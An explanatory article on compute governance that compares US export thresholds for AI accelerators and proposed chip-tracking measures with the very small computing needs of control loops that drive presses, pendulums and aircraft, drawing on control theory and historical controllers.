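# How Little Computing Is Needed to Command Dangerous Physical Equipment, and What That Means for Controls on Chips

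## What do controls on AI chips cover, and what makes a machine move?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. In practice, most of it concerns accelerators, which are chips built to do the many multiplications that large AI models require in training and use. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed going further, with chips that report their location, count their calculations or stop working when a licence expires.

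Physical harm is one of the reasons governments give for controlling AI chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security widened its export rules in November 2026, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists better weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons among the things advanced models could help a hostile state develop. But the parts of a machine that break things or hurt people are motors, valves, heaters and circuit breakers, and switching them on doesn't require an accelerator. Often a small, cheap chip is enough, and sometimes no chip is needed. So how much a control on accelerators can prevent depends on which part of the job needs the computing.

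### From a decision to a moving part

Suppose a hydraulic press bends sheet steel into brackets, and someone decides that it should make two hundred this morning. Whoever or whatever makes that decision is the planner, which could be a foreman, a scheduling program or an AI model. The planner then issues a command, which for a press is a short list of how far the ram should travel, how hard it should push and how many strokes it should make.

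The controller turns commands and sensor readings into signals for the machine's moving parts. In a modern factory, it is usually a rugged industrial computer. For decades it was a panel of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. An analog circuit or a rotating cam can also serve as a controller. Most household appliances use a microcontroller, a small chip with its own processor, memory, and input and output pins, made to run one device.

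The controller's output is weak. A typical industrial signal is 24 volts at a small current, which is enough to light an indicator lamp but far too little to bend steel. Other components use this signal to switch a much larger power supply. In an electric machine, these are the power electronics, transistors that let a small current switch a large one. In the hydraulic press, the signal feeds a coil, the coil shifts a valve, and the valve lets in oil that a pump has put under high pressure. The oil drives the ram. Engineers call the part that acts on the world the actuator. Here it is the cylinder and ram, but in other machines it may be a motor or a heater. All of the force comes from the pump and the mains supply, and the controller determines when it is applied.

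Sensors then measure the ram's position and the oil pressure, and the controller compares both with their targets and adjusts the valve. This repeated cycle is called the control loop. A press normally also has an interlock, a device that physically prevents a stroke unless a safe condition is met, in this case that the guard in front of the tool is shut. The interlock is often a plain switch that cuts the current to the valve when the guard is opened, whatever signal the controller is sending.

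The size of the force has very little to do with the difficulty of the computing. A press that could flatten a car and a bench press that crimps cable ends can share the same model of controller, and the difference between them lies in the pump, the valve and the steel. Planning is another matter. Designing the bracket, or working out a schedule for a whole factory, might occupy a large AI model in a data centre, or it might occupy a person with a pencil. The command that reaches the press is the same either way. (Some machines blur this division, since a vehicle that steers by camera has to interpret pictures inside the loop itself.)

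### Why regulators chose the accelerator

The usual case for compute governance rests on three properties of computing power, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, collects from earlier writers. Computing power is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licences. It is also quantifiable, because regulators can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and treat the total as a rough proxy for what the model can do. Training data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and measure, since they are files and ideas that copy easily.

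Controls can keep a product from a buyer only if few firms make it. According to Ansari, three companies dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips in 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Fewer than two dozen chip factories (fabs) could make chips finer than the 14-nanometre generation. The most advanced fabs depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which are also subject to export restrictions.

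The argument has weak points even for AI models. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds, which is much harder to detect than training in one big data centre. China is also spending heavily to end its dependence on foreign fabs. Ansari concludes that hardware controls can work only for a limited time.

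The argument hardly applies to the press controller. The device draws little power and sits in a cabinet on the factory floor, so it is not detectable in the relevant sense. Counting its operations would be possible but pointless, because nobody could tell from the count whether the actuator at the other end lifts a garage door or a furnace lid.

### The export line in December 2026

Some rules count the operations in a whole training run. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. Export controls need a number for each chip, and the American one is total processing performance, or TPP:

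TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate is the basic step of AI arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The score includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, so the score rises with precision as well as speed. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800.

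That figure is the main threshold the United States set in October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced chips. Chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area can fall under the entry at scores as low as 1,600. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre accelerator, scores roughly 15,800.

Two rules in 2026 changed the treatment of chips above the threshold. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its licensing policy for exports to China and Macau of chips that score under 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, including the H200. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but if they meet certain conditions, officials now judge the application case by case instead of presuming refusal. The 21,000 limit is a second threshold above the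 first, which still applies.

The November rule, by contrast, tightened controls. It took effect on 19 November and closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. That total equals 2,500 chips rated at exactly 4,800 TPP, or about 760 H200s. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with US headquarters, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU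 Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), lists no new per-chip figure among the main changes, so 4,800 TPP appears to remain the main threshold, far above the performance of a microcontroller.

### Building the rule into the chip

Once a chip has left the country, an export licence does little to stop the buyer from passing it on. This has led to interest in chip-level enforcement, which applies a rule through the chip itself, either by restricting who gets it or by building the restriction into it. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by purpose and rated how close each one is to use. Several appear twice because their easy and hard versions are at different stages.

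| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; spotting AI workloads at cooperative providers; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud providers refusing access; export controls; licensing by self-report |
| Near-term | Spotting workloads that someone has disguised; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking by software; chip registries | Signed status reports from chips, using existing commercial security features | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
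| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of what a training run did; records from a sealed guard processor; status reports that would withstand a state's attack | Off-switches in the hardware; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Networking limits inside the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

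The top row is mostly paperwork, metering and site visits. The third row includes chips that block their own use, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear "hardware controls", and most of what a treaty between rivals would need. The table reflects one author's reading of published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and nobody tested the mechanisms side by side. A different reader would probably find the same broad pattern.

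Location tracking is the furthest along of the newer ideas. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Off-switches are much further away. In the most detailed design, by an engineer named Petrie, thousands of security blocks are scattered across the chip, and each shuts down the logic it guards unless it periodically receives a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, half a per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 are enough once a designer adds defences against attackers who study the chip's power draw or disturb its voltage.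 Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. An attacker who owns the chip can also take it to a laboratory. Ansari accepts this and aims for less than perfect protection. Cheating should cost an ordinary company more than complying, and a state that tampers with its chips should leave traces that an inspector could find.

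Congress has pursued one of the easier controls in the table. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. It would require Nvidia and its competitors to add technology that verifies a chip's location before they export it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee passed a less strict version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) describes that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a critic who disclaims any legal training but quotes the text at length. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment, up from 180 days, to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as a mechanism, so a chip could comply with nothing new inside it. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four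 years. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, which gives a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even this, and in March 2026 called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own engineers may disagree. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already run on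 H100 chips and complains that the industry wants proof at global scale before it will allow the deployment that could provide it.

Foster is hardly a neutral witness, but a more recent announcement from Nvidia is stronger evidence than a remembered conversation. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that on 1 December the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that software tracking cannot be done. The industry's objection that it is "untested" still has some force when it comes to smugglers who try to fool the software.

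In early December the bill was not yet law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still considering location trackers for some chips, and quoted one advocate's estimate of up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending export measures would pass. Two days later McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thought Congress likely to pass three by the end of the year, including one that would write limits on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law. Foster wants to go further in the new year and require a licence to operate an advanced chip, checked before the chip can connect. That requirement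 would fall in the third row of the table.

### Two places for a chip to say no

All of these measures act on accelerators. A different proposal puts the enforcement inside the equipment, in a checking chip. This is secure hardware that allows an action only after verifying a signature, a licence or a proof that the action meets a stated rule. In the press, the chip would sit between the controller and the valve coil and block the current unless it received a valid signature. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's "provable contracts" are an ambitious version of this proposal.

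A limit on accelerators affects the planner, and only when the planner is a large AI model. A checking chip acts at the last step before motion and involves no performance threshold. It applies equally to commands from a foreman, a script or an AI, but only on machines that have the chip fitted and whose owners have not bypassed it.

Limits on accelerators depend heavily on where the threshold is set. The United States faced the same issue when it controlled exports of supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence for computers above a set score, which was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced that measure with a newer one. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart examined the policy for the government in *Building on the Basics* (1995),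 and Goodman and Wolcott published a second study of it in 1998. They argued that such a control makes sense only if important military problems require high-performance computers, countries of concern have the skill to use the machines for those problems, and governments can control the machines.

A performance threshold has to fit between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the power of the best computer that anyone can get without permission, because so many are on sale, or they are so small and easy to resell, that no licence system could keep track of them. The ceiling is the least computing power needed for the application that worries the government. If the application needs less than the floor, no threshold can restrict it, because people can run it on computers they can get without a licence.

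Many military applications failed this test in the 1990s because computers on open sale could already handle them. The designers of the first nuclear weapons had worked with far less computing power, using desk calculators and punched-card machines. The floor also kept rising as ordinary computers improved, so an application that a threshold could restrain one year might fall below it a few years later. For a press, or any other machine with an actuator, the figure to compare with that floor is the amount of computing its control loop uses.

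## How much computing does a control loop need?

The simplest control loop makes one decision, whether to switch something on. A room thermostat set to 20°C might follow this rule, where T is the temperature:

heater on if T < 19.5; heater off if T > 20.5; otherwise no change

The gap between the two limits keeps the heater from clicking on and off every few seconds. This method, called on-off control, takes at most two comparisons per update and no multiplication. Many thermostats do it with a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms and opens a contact, so the strip is both sensor and controller. The weakness of on-off control is that the temperature keeps drifting between the limits, and it overshoots them if the heater stays hot after the current stops.

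Much of what a factory controller does is also switching, but on several conditions at once. For the pump motor of a hydraulic press, the rule could be

run = (start OR run) AND guard AND NOT stop

where each word stands for a signal that is either on or off. The "run" on the right is the value from the previous update, which is why the motor keeps turning after the operator lets go of the start button. Opening the guard or pressing stop ends it. The line contains four logical operations. A timer adds a count and a comparison, and with enough lines and timers an engineer can run a lift, a washing machine or a packaging line. This is sequence logic.

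The AVR family of 8-bit microcontrollers is convenient for estimating computing time because it is cheap and thoroughly documented. The Arduino Uno hobby board uses an AVR running at 16 MHz, or 16 million clock cycles a second. Many of the chip's more than 100 instructions take a single cycle, according to Lloyd Clark of Microchip, the company that makes it. If each logical operation takes three cycles, to allow for fetching and storing the signals, a program of 1,000 lines like the one above would take 12,000 cycles, or three quarters of a millisecond.

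### Three multiplications

Holding a ram at an exact position, or a motor at a steady speed, takes more than switching. The usual method is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. At each update k, the controller subtracts the measurement from the target to get an error e(k), and then calculates an output u(k):

u(k) = Kp·e(k) + Ki·[e(0) + e(1) + … + e(k)] + Kd·[e(k) − e(k−1)]

The proportional term pushes harder the further the machine is from its target. On its own, it usually leaves the machine short of the target, because the push fades as the error shrinks. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists eventually produces a large correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the approach. Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, are fixed numbers that suit the machine.

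The running sum is a nuisance to store, but it drops out if the controller calculates only the change in output since the last update. Subtracting the formula for u(k−1) from the one for u(k) leaves

u(k) = u(k−1) + a·e(k) + b·e(k−1) + c·e(k−2)

with a = Kp + Ki + Kd, b = −(Kp + 2Kd) and c = Kd. An engineer works out a, b and c once, in advance. After that, each update takes three multiplications and three additions.

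Suppose the press ram is closing on its target, and the last three errors were 10, 8 and 6 millimetres. With Kp = 2, Ki = 0.1 and Kd = 1, the coefficients are a = 3.1, b = −4 and c = 1. The change in output is 3.1 × 6 − 4 × 8 + 1 × 10 = −3.4. If the output is the valve opening in per cent, the valve closes by 3.4 percentage points. The controller repeats this calculation at every update, so 1,000 updates a second require 3,000 multiplications a second.

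How much of a 16 MHz chip's time this takes depends on how carefully someone writes the program. Most AVR chips can multiply two 8-bit numbers in hardware in two cycles, according to Microchip. Eight bits give only 256 levels, which is coarse for a press, so a programmer would more likely use 16-bit numbers and build each multiplication out of four 8-bit ones. The instructions for this in Microchip's *Status Register (SREG) and Boolean Formula*, a page of the AVR manual, add up to 20 cycles, and adding the result to a running total takes about four more. Doing this three times per update takes about 72 cycles, or less than half a per cent of the chip's time at 1,000 updates a second.

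The smallest AVR chips have no hardware multiplier, but they can multiply by shifting and adding, much as people do long multiplication on paper. Atmel, which designed the AVR, published a routine in *AVR200* (2009) that multiplies two signed 8-bit numbers this way in 73 cycles, plus the return to the main program. A control loop that did three of these multiplications 1,000 times a second would spend about 1.4 per cent of a 16 MHz chip's cycles on them.

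A complete PID routine takes more computing than the bare arithmetic. Atmel's *AVR221* (2006) supplies one in the C programming language that runs on every AVR chip, uses 534 bytes of program memory and takes 877 cycles per update. It uses the version of the formula with the running sum and includes checks that keep the numbers within range. A thousand updates a second would take 877,000 cycles, about 5.5 per cent of the 16 million available each second. The chip could in theory run 18 such loops, though it would have no time left to read the sensors.

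One of those range checks matters for safety. If the ram jams, the error persists and the sum of past errors keeps growing. When the jam clears, the controller pushes far too hard until the sum falls back down. Engineers call this integral windup. Atmel's *AVR221* prevents it by capping the sum, which takes a comparison. The incremental form has no sum to cap, and limiting u(k) itself prevents windup.

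A thousand updates a second is a round figure, and the right rate depends on the machine. Atmel advises making the interval between updates shorter than the machine's shortest response time. An oven changes so slowly that one update a second is plenty. Valenti (2004), in *AN937*, another manufacturer's guide to PID, writes that a weak processor is much less of a problem for temperature control than for motor control. The innermost loop of an electric motor drive, which regulates current, can run at 20,000 updates a second. At that rate, Atmel's 877-cycle routine would need 17.5 million cycles a second, more than the processor has, though the 72 cycles of bare 16-bit arithmetic would take only 9 per cent of its capacity.

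Signal processing, by contrast, can take up most of such a chip's capacity. Clark programmed an AVR to decode data from audio tones, which means sampling a signal thousands of times a second and filtering it. Microchip reports that the most demanding case, a near-ultrasonic signal sampled 50,000 times a second, took up 66.6 per cent of a 16 MHz chip's capacity. Even decoding an ordinary audio tone at 6,250 samples a second took 29.3 per cent, over five times as much as Atmel's PID routine at 1,000 updates a second.

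The hard part of PID is choosing the gains, and that happens before the loop runs. In the Ziegler–Nichols method, an engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the machine oscillates steadily. A short table of multipliers converts that gain and the oscillation period into starting values for all three gains, which the engineer then adjusts by trial. Tuning doesn't require a faster chip in the machine, and it often requires little theory. Drawing on his consulting and teaching experience, Wescott (2016) argued in *PID Without a PhD* that some control problems demand real expertise, but a great many can be solved with simple controllers and no formal control theory.

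PID has limits that extra arithmetic won't remove. Atmel warns in *AVR221* that it may work badly, or only near one operating point, on an unstable system whose response to the same push depends on its current state. The remedy may be a different set of gains for each operating range, which takes a few comparisons, or a different control method.

### The same sum without a program

A PID controller can work without a processor. Its three terms can be voltages in a circuit built around operational amplifiers, common components that greatly amplify the difference between two voltages. An amplifier produces the proportional term when one resistor connects its output back to its input and another sits in front of the input. The output then settles at the input voltage multiplied by the ratio of the two resistances.

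Now replace the resistor on the feedback path with a capacitor, which stores charge. As long as there is an error, current flows and the charge builds up, so the output voltage is the accumulated error. Put the capacitor in front of the input instead, and current flows only while the error is changing, which gives the derivative. A last amplifier joins the three signals through resistors, where their currents add. Leaving aside the minus signs that these amplifiers introduce, the circuit computes

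u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

continuously, with no updates to count. The gains are properties of the parts. For the integral term, Ki = 1/(R × C), so a resistor of one million ohms and a capacitor of one millionth of a farad give a gain of 1 per second. To retune the loop, a technician turns a knob on a variable resistor.

Microcontrollers displaced analog circuits partly because analog parts drift with temperature and age, and changing the control method means rewiring the circuit. But many loops tolerate some drift, and a regulator can't measure a circuit like this one in operations per second. The American control-list entry for advanced chips applies to integrated circuits with at least one digital processing unit, so the analog version has no performance score under that entry.

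### Feedback from the whole state

Some machines need a controller that looks at several quantities together. The standard example is a pendulum balanced upright on a motorised cart. Pushing the cart to correct the angle also moves the cart, which may run out of track. Engineers describe the system by its state, a list of numbers that sums up everything about the present that affects the future. For the cart these are its position and speed, and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. State feedback multiplies each by its own gain and adds the results:

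u = −(k1·x1 + k2·x2 + k3·x3 + k4·x4)

This takes four multiplications, one more than PID. The count is n × m for n state variables and m actuators, so a machine with 12 state variables and four motors needs 48 multiplications.

The count rises faster if sensors can't measure the whole state. The cart might have sensors for position and angle but none for the two speeds. The controller then runs a small model of the machine alongside the real one and corrects it with each new measurement:

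x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + L·[y(k) − C·x̂(k)]

Here x̂ is the estimated state, y holds the measurements, and A, B, C and L are fixed tables of numbers. For the cart, A requires 16 multiplications, B four and L eight. C requires none, because it only picks out the two variables that the sensors measure. The feedback itself takes another four, for a total of 32. At 24 cycles each, they would take 768 cycles per update. At 1,000 updates a second, that is just under 5 per cent of the 16 MHz chip's time. Real code would be slower, since the chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory.

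The table A has n × n entries, so the work grows with the square of the number of variables. A model with 100 variables takes about 10,000 multiplications per update, or 10 million a second at the same rate. This is about 15 times more 16-bit arithmetic than a 16 MHz AVR can do, and would call for a faster microcontroller. Designers usually simplify the model long before that. (Controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every update, or run a neural network, can cost far more.)

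### The microcontroller on the export scale

The export rule's formula for total processing performance (TPP) makes it possible to put the AVR on the same scale as an AI accelerator. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses the highest rate of multiply-accumulates that is theoretically possible, and adds up all the processing units on the chip. An AVR has one. The code in Microchip's *Example 3*, a worked example of an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, uses one multiplication and two additions, which take four cycles in all. A 16 MHz chip can therefore do at most 4 million a second, or 0.000004 trillion:

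TPP = 2 × 0.000004 × 8 = 0.000064

The main threshold of 4,800 TPP is 75 million times the TPP of one AVR chip. A data centre would need nearly 190 billion of these chips to reach the November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

The figure depends on a few assumptions, most of which raise the microcontroller's score, but the microcontroller falls far short whichever of them is changed. The four cycles leave out loading the numbers, which can double the time. Some AVR chips run at 20 MHz, which raises the score to 0.00008 and lowers the ratio to 60 million. The rule requires the highest score across all the bit lengths a chip can handle, and 16-bit arithmetic gives the AVR a lower score, about 0.00002, because a multiply-accumulate takes 24 cycles instead of four. Against the lower threshold of 1,600, for dense data-centre chips, the ratio is 25 million.

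A chip's score measures how much computing it could do if it did nothing but multiply, and a control loop uses only a fraction of that. The next table applies the same formula to the loops, assuming 16-bit numbers and 1,000 updates a second.

| Loop | Multiplications per update | Multiplications per second | TPP in use | Loops needed to reach 4,800 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off control or sequence logic | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
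| PID | 3 | 3,000 | 0.0000001 | 50 billion |
| State feedback, 4 variables | 4 | 4,000 | 0.00000013 | 38 billion |
| State feedback with an estimated state, 4 variables | 32 | 32,000 | 0.000001 | 4.7 billion |
| State feedback with an estimated state, 100 variables | About 10,000 | 10 million | 0.0003 | 15 million |

TPP was designed for AI workloads and does not count comparisons, timers or sensor readings, which make up much of a controller's work. A measure that included them would raise the numbers in the table, perhaps by a factor of 10 or 100 for the simple loops, but not by a factor of a billion. These loops need far less computing than Goodman and Wolcott's floor, the power that anyone can get without a licence. A licensing threshold low enough to cover a PID loop would also cover washing machines.

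### How little information keeps a pendulum upright

These counts are for particular formulas, and a cleverer design might need less computing. Control theorists have found a hard minimum for a related quantity, the amount of information that must pass from the sensor to the controller. The data-rate theorem gives this minimum for unstable systems, in which small deviations grow unless corrected.

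Over one time step, a linear system multiplies its deviations by fixed factors, one for each of certain directions in its state. These factors are the eigenvalues, written λ. A deviation grows if the size of its eigenvalue, |λ|, is greater than 1, and shrinks by itself if |λ| is less than 1. To stabilise the system, the channel from sensor to controller must carry R bits per step, where

R > sum of log2|λ| over all eigenvalues with |λ| > 1

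*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the earliest versions of the result to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, proved more general versions. Nair and Evans, and later Sahai and Mitter, extended the result to systems with noise.

The reason is easiest to see with a single variable. Suppose the controller has narrowed the state down to an interval 1 millimetre wide, and λ = 4, so that one step later the interval is 4 millimetres wide. The controller can push the whole interval left or right, but only new information can narrow it. Getting back to 1 millimetre means finding out which quarter of the interval the state is in, which takes log2(4) = 2 bits. With fewer bits, the uncertainty grows at every step, however much force the actuator has. With exactly 2 bits it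 stays the same size, which is why Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, give the condition as a strict inequality.

Take a weight on a light rod 1 metre long, balanced upright. Near the vertical, its angle θ follows the equation

d²θ/dt² = (g/l)·θ

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and l is the length. One solution grows as e^(rt), with r = √(9.81/1), about 3.13 per second. The other shrinks at the same rate and needs no information. Over a step of T seconds the growing part has λ = e^(3.13T), and log2 of that is 4.52T. Dividing by T gives about 4.5 bits per second, whatever the length of the step. Put another way, the pendulum's lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and one bit is enough to halve the uncertainty again.

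Shorter pendulums fall faster, so they need a higher minimum data rate, about 14 bits per second at 10 centimetres. An ordinary sensor that gives a 10-bit reading 1,000 times a second supplies 10,000 bits per second, about 2,200 times the minimum for the 1-metre pendulum.

A real channel sends whole messages, so 4.5 bits per second might be hard to achieve in practice. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact requirement for systems with one variable. If the deviation grows by a factor *a* per step, the sensor needs to choose among ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down. Two messages, or one bit, are therefore enough whenever *a* is less than 2, and according to the paper many realistic systems fall in that range. The growing part of the pendulum's motion counts as a single variable, which combines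 the angle with the rate of turn. At five updates per second, *a* is 1.87, so one bit per update is enough. At four updates per second, *a* is 2.19 and one bit is not enough, because four bits per second is less than 4.5.

If disturbances never exceed a known size B per step, the control law is very short. The sensor reports only whether the deviation is positive or negative. The controller keeps a running bound C on the size of the deviation, applies a correction of (a/2)·C against the deviation, and then updates the bound to (a/2)·C + B. Kostina and colleagues show that the deviation eventually stays within B/(1 − a/2), the tightest limit that any method using one bit per step can guarantee. For the pendulum, this limit is about 2.1 times B at 100 updates a second. At five updates a second it is 15 times B, and B itself is larger because disturbances have longer to act during each step.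 The deviation would still be bounded, but the pendulum would swing much more widely.

The theorem covers only stability, and most uses of a machine require more than that. An oven is already stable, since it cools when the heater is off, so stabilising it takes zero bits, but baking bread still requires a thermometer. Tighter accuracy, a faster response and less predictable conditions all require more information. The simple scheme fails when disturbances have no upper limit, because a single large one can push the deviation outside the bound. The fix is to use an occasional bit to check that the bound still holds, and to widen the search rapidly when it doesn't. Kostina and colleagues prove that one bit per step is still enough.

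The minimum data rate is higher when the controller does not know the machine exactly. If the growth factor is known to be 3.35, the minimum is 1.74 bits per step. If it could be anywhere from 2.65 to 3.35, the formula that Okano and Ishii derived for such cases gives 1.88, even though 3.35 is the worst case, because the controller's predictions are less certain. Delay is a separate problem, because the error grows until it is corrected. The 1-metre pendulum's lean grows by 37 per cent in a tenth of a second without correction, and after half a second it is almost five times as large, by which point a linear model may no longer apply. Kawan and Yüksel point out that linear approximations work well for keeping a system near one point but hardly work for controlling it from any starting position, so the figure of 4.5 bits covers balancing the pendulum but not swinging it up from rest.

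The theorem also puts no limit on computation. It allows the sensor and the controller to perform any calculation on everything they have received so far, so a system could in principle need few bits but a great deal of arithmetic. The low data rate therefore doesn't prove that a cheap chip is enough. The cycle counts are the evidence for that, and for the pendulum both the data rate and the cycle count are low. In the one-bit scheme with bounded disturbances, the sensor checks a sign, and the controller does one multiplication and one addition per update.

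## What have dangerous machines been run on so far?

Engineers automated presses, lifts and rolling mills long before chips existed. Relays controlled most of these machines. In a relay, current turns a coil of wire into a magnet, which pulls a nearby springy metal contact open or closed.

Two relays can take a hydraulic press through a full stroke. One opens the valve that lowers the ram, and the other opens the valve that raises it. The press also needs a switch at the top that opens when the ram is fully raised, and one at the bottom that closes when the ram has finished its downward stroke.

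1. The operator presses start with the guard shut. Current reaches the coil of Down, and the ram descends. A second contact on Down bridges the start button, so the relay stays on after the operator lets go.
2. As the ram leaves the top, the top switch closes. Up stays off, because it needs the bottom switch as well.
3. The ram closes the bottom switch, which turns on Up. One contact on Up cuts the current to Down. Another bridges the bottom switch, so Up stays on while the ram rises.
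4. The ram opens the top switch, and Up turns off. Both relays are now off, and the press waits for the next start.

The panel's only memory is the on/off state of its two relays, which is 2 bits. A relay switches in about a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough to control a ram that takes a second or more to travel.

A cam timer can run a sequence with even less. A small motor turns a shaft at a constant speed, and shaped discs on the shaft push switches open and closed. If the shaft turns once a minute, a raised section around a quarter of a disc's edge holds its switch closed for 15 seconds. In industrial machines, the cams often operated hydraulic valves. Factories also used drums with movable pegs that a fitter could rearrange by hand to change the sequence. A drum with eight rows of pegs and 60 positions holds 480 on-or-off settings, which would fill 60 bytes of a computer's memory.

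A timer shaft that turns at a constant speed gives every step a fixed length, but some steps, such as heating water, vary in length. In washing machines, one of the cams switched off the timer's motor while the water heated, and the thermostat then restarted the motor.

### The first programmable controllers

Relay systems were hard to change because a new sequence meant rewiring the panel, and finding a fault in a big panel was slow. In 1968 the automatic transmission division of General Motors asked for an electronic replacement. Bedford Associates won the bid and built its controller in 1969, calling it the 084 because it was the firm's eighty-fourth project. It set up a company, Modicon, to sell the device. One of the first 084s ran at General Motors for nearly twenty years.

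Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, made a rival, the PDP-14, and shipped the first one in June 1969 to run a gear-grinding machine. The PDP-14 could hold 4,096 12-bit instructions, about 6 kilobytes, and used on-off logic with up to 256 inputs and 255 outputs.

Both machines were early programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, the rugged industrial computers that now run most automated plants. A PLC reads all its inputs, works through its program from top to bottom, sets its outputs and starts again, usually many times a second. The usual programming language, ladder logic, looks like a relay wiring diagram, so factory electricians could read it without learning to program. Today's PLCs range from a single small box to racks with thousands of inputs and outputs, and some have as much processing power as a desktop computer. They also handle motion control and networking, but their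 most basic function is still to imitate relays. On a large press, the designer may use two PLCs and let the ram come down only when both signal that it can, in case one fails.

### An Apollo computer in a fighter

NASA's F-8 is a more demanding case than a press because an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait if something goes wrong. The F-8C Crusader was a US Navy fighter capable of 1.8 times the speed of sound. NASA replaced the mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces with electrical signals, an arrangement known as fly-by-wire. On 25 May 1972 Gary Krier flew the modified aircraft with no mechanical backup.

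The main flight computer came from the Apollo moon programme. Deets gives its specifications in *Design and Development Experience with a Digital Fly-by-Wire Control System*. It had 36,864 words of read-only memory and 2,048 words of writable memory, with 15 usable bits in each word. An addition took 23.4 microseconds and a multiplication 46.8. The computer repeated its main flight-control cycle every 30 milliseconds, long enough for about 640 multiplications if it did nothing else. The 16 MHz AVR chip described in the previous section multiplies 16-bit numbers about 37 times as fast. The Apollo computer would score roughly 0.0000004 TPP on the export-control scale, so it would take about 11 billion of them to reach 4,800.

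This was only just enough. The flight-control program took up as much as 91 per cent of the computer's time, according to Bairnsfather's *Man-Rated Flight Software for the F-8 DFBW Program*, an account from the Draper Laboratory, which wrote the software. The standard Apollo method of recovering from faults would have pushed the load dangerously close to 100 per cent, so the programmers had to choose a method that used twice the memory. Memory was less of a problem, since the flight-control code came to 5,586 words, or about 10 kilobytes.

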